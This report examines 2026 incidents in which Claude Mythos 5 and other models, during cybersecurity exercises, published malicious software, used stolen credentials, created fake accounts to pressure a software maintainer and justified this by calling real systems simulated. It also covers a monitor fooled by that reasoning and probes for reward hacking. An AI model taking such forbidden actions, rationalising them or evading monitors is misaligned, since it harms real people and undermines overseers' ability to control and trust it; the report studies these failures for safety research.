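In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

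Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It also had not closely tracked what it later called biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts, starting with about 141,000 and later extending the search to 481 million.

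Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and researchers then used internal tools to test whether it believed this. Behavioural experiments gave good reason to doubt that it had weighed the evidence fairly. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described about 1% of it as coming from real systems.

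The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be from about 11% to 88%. The model still went on acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without these signs. Only telling it outright that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the software by the original route.

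The internal evidence supported the same conclusion, but much more weakly. Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in text without needing a question, gave some sign that the surroundings were real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called them simulated. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored high on 11.6% of tokens in sentences about a simulation, against 8.2% in comparable sentences.

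The text readers also showed stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model denied doing harm. Anthropic points out that these signs may be innocent, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the text reader may simply have described that argument. It considers the internal results inconclusive by themselves and places more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions.

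Neither main tool in this investigation separates activations into a dictionary of latents. Anthropic had used SAEs extensively on Mythos Preview five months earlier, so its choice of tools here suggests that text readers had become at least as useful for explaining a known incident.

### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic tested one of its own safeguards, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 that reads transcripts after the fact and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did during the incident, because the talk of a simulation in the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no harm was occurring. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

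Hiding the reasoning does not work in every case. In another incident, the monitor caught an internal research model only because it had identified and described the harm it was doing.

Detectors built for one specific danger did better. Anthropic scored the models' actions with the probe classifiers it uses to guard against cyberattacks in its released models, and the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main incidents. But the models had been asked to attack something, and the classifiers cannot easily distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones. They flag so much legitimate work that Anthropic turns them off for cybersecurity exercises.

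A detector for cheating might be more discriminating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes built to detect it. Goodfire tested three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests of AI agents and counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. The count includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions, so much of it is far milder than breaking into a company.

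Goodfire started from the named concept. It took two kinds of simple artificial code examples and subtracted the average activations for one kind from those for the other. To check what the resulting direction meant, it looked for the internet texts that activated the direction most. These included a passage about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and one about an AI system that cheated by hiding information it would need later.

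Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by monitors that read the models' written reasoning, and that the probes worked on data very different from their training examples. This result is a stronger case for looking inside a model than most of Anthropic's examples, because it compares the probes with another monitor rather than with a person who already knows where to look. It also supports the targeted approach, because nobody had to separate the models' other features first.

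The internet texts are evidence that the direction is related to cheating. But both passages are about someone else's cheating, so the probe might also raise an alarm when a model is only reading about cheating.

The high rate of cheating also makes the probes' alarms more reliable than they would be where cheating is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half of all attempts involve cheating, but fewer than 2% are correct if only one attempt in a thousand does. A developer could use such a probe to find training tasks that encourage cheating, even if the probe were too unreliable to stop individual conversations in real use.

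### The UK AI Security Institute incident

Mythos 5 also caused an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access for a cybersecurity exercise.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise. In ten of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) describes as an attempted supply-chain attack, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its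 maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that protect Anthropic's general releases.

Earlier internal checks had flagged this conduct only in general terms. Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview had connected latents for manipulation and concealment with rule-breaking, and its audit of Mythos 5 had found signs that the model was aware of transgressing when it acted recklessly. An overseer who read those findings would have known that the model might break rules to finish a task. But the findings concerned milder behaviour, Anthropic still rated overall misalignment as low, and the incident came to light through network traffic.

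The institute's researchers then tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

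Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as improved training and greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic's September assessment had already found an improvement in a simulation that reproduced behaviour from both sets of incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

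Suppressing the models' recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, might not settle the dispute, because the results would be hard to interpret. Recognizing a test can make a model behave better or worse. Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed this recognition, but Mythos 5 seems to have used the idea of a simulation as an excuse. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, Anthropic found that it had described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Suppressing that belief might make the model more careful with strangers and less careful to please an evaluator, and a single misalignment score would mix the two effects.

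### Errors that nobody has counted

Developers decide which of these cases to publish. The episodes from the Mythos Preview pipeline are a few chosen from many, and Anthropic doesn't report how many flagged transcripts turned out to be harmless. The control with 2,700 turns of real work is an exception, but it covers only the text reader and one concept. Without more such counts, an outsider can't tell whether one in ten of the cases that reached reviewers was serious, or one in a thousand.

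Anthropic also used Claude models to group the transcripts and grade much of the behaviour, and trained the text reader from a version of the model under study. If these systems share a blind spot, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tools. For example, a Claude grader might accept an excuse that also convinced the model offering it, as the monitor did in the Mythos 5 incident.

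Misses are even harder to count than catches, because someone has to find them by other means. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for a first alignment review, and the model passed. *Section 4a*, a summary of that part of the system card, notes that the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later.

A developer could estimate how much its pipeline misses by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Serious misconduct is rare enough that the sample would have to be large. If one unflagged transcript in 10,000 contained it, reading 1,000 of them would give about a 10% chance of finding at least one case. Planting known examples among the transcripts would take less work, but would measure only how well the pipeline catches examples of that kind.

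Nobody has yet run an audit that accounts for nearly all of a frontier model's features, so these targeted searches can't be compared with the kind of audit that supporters of full separation want. Even a partial comparison would help. In principle, researchers could easily test Anthropic's guess that its SAE was too small to learn a latent for graders by training a much larger SAE on the same model and running it on the transcript with the deleted test.
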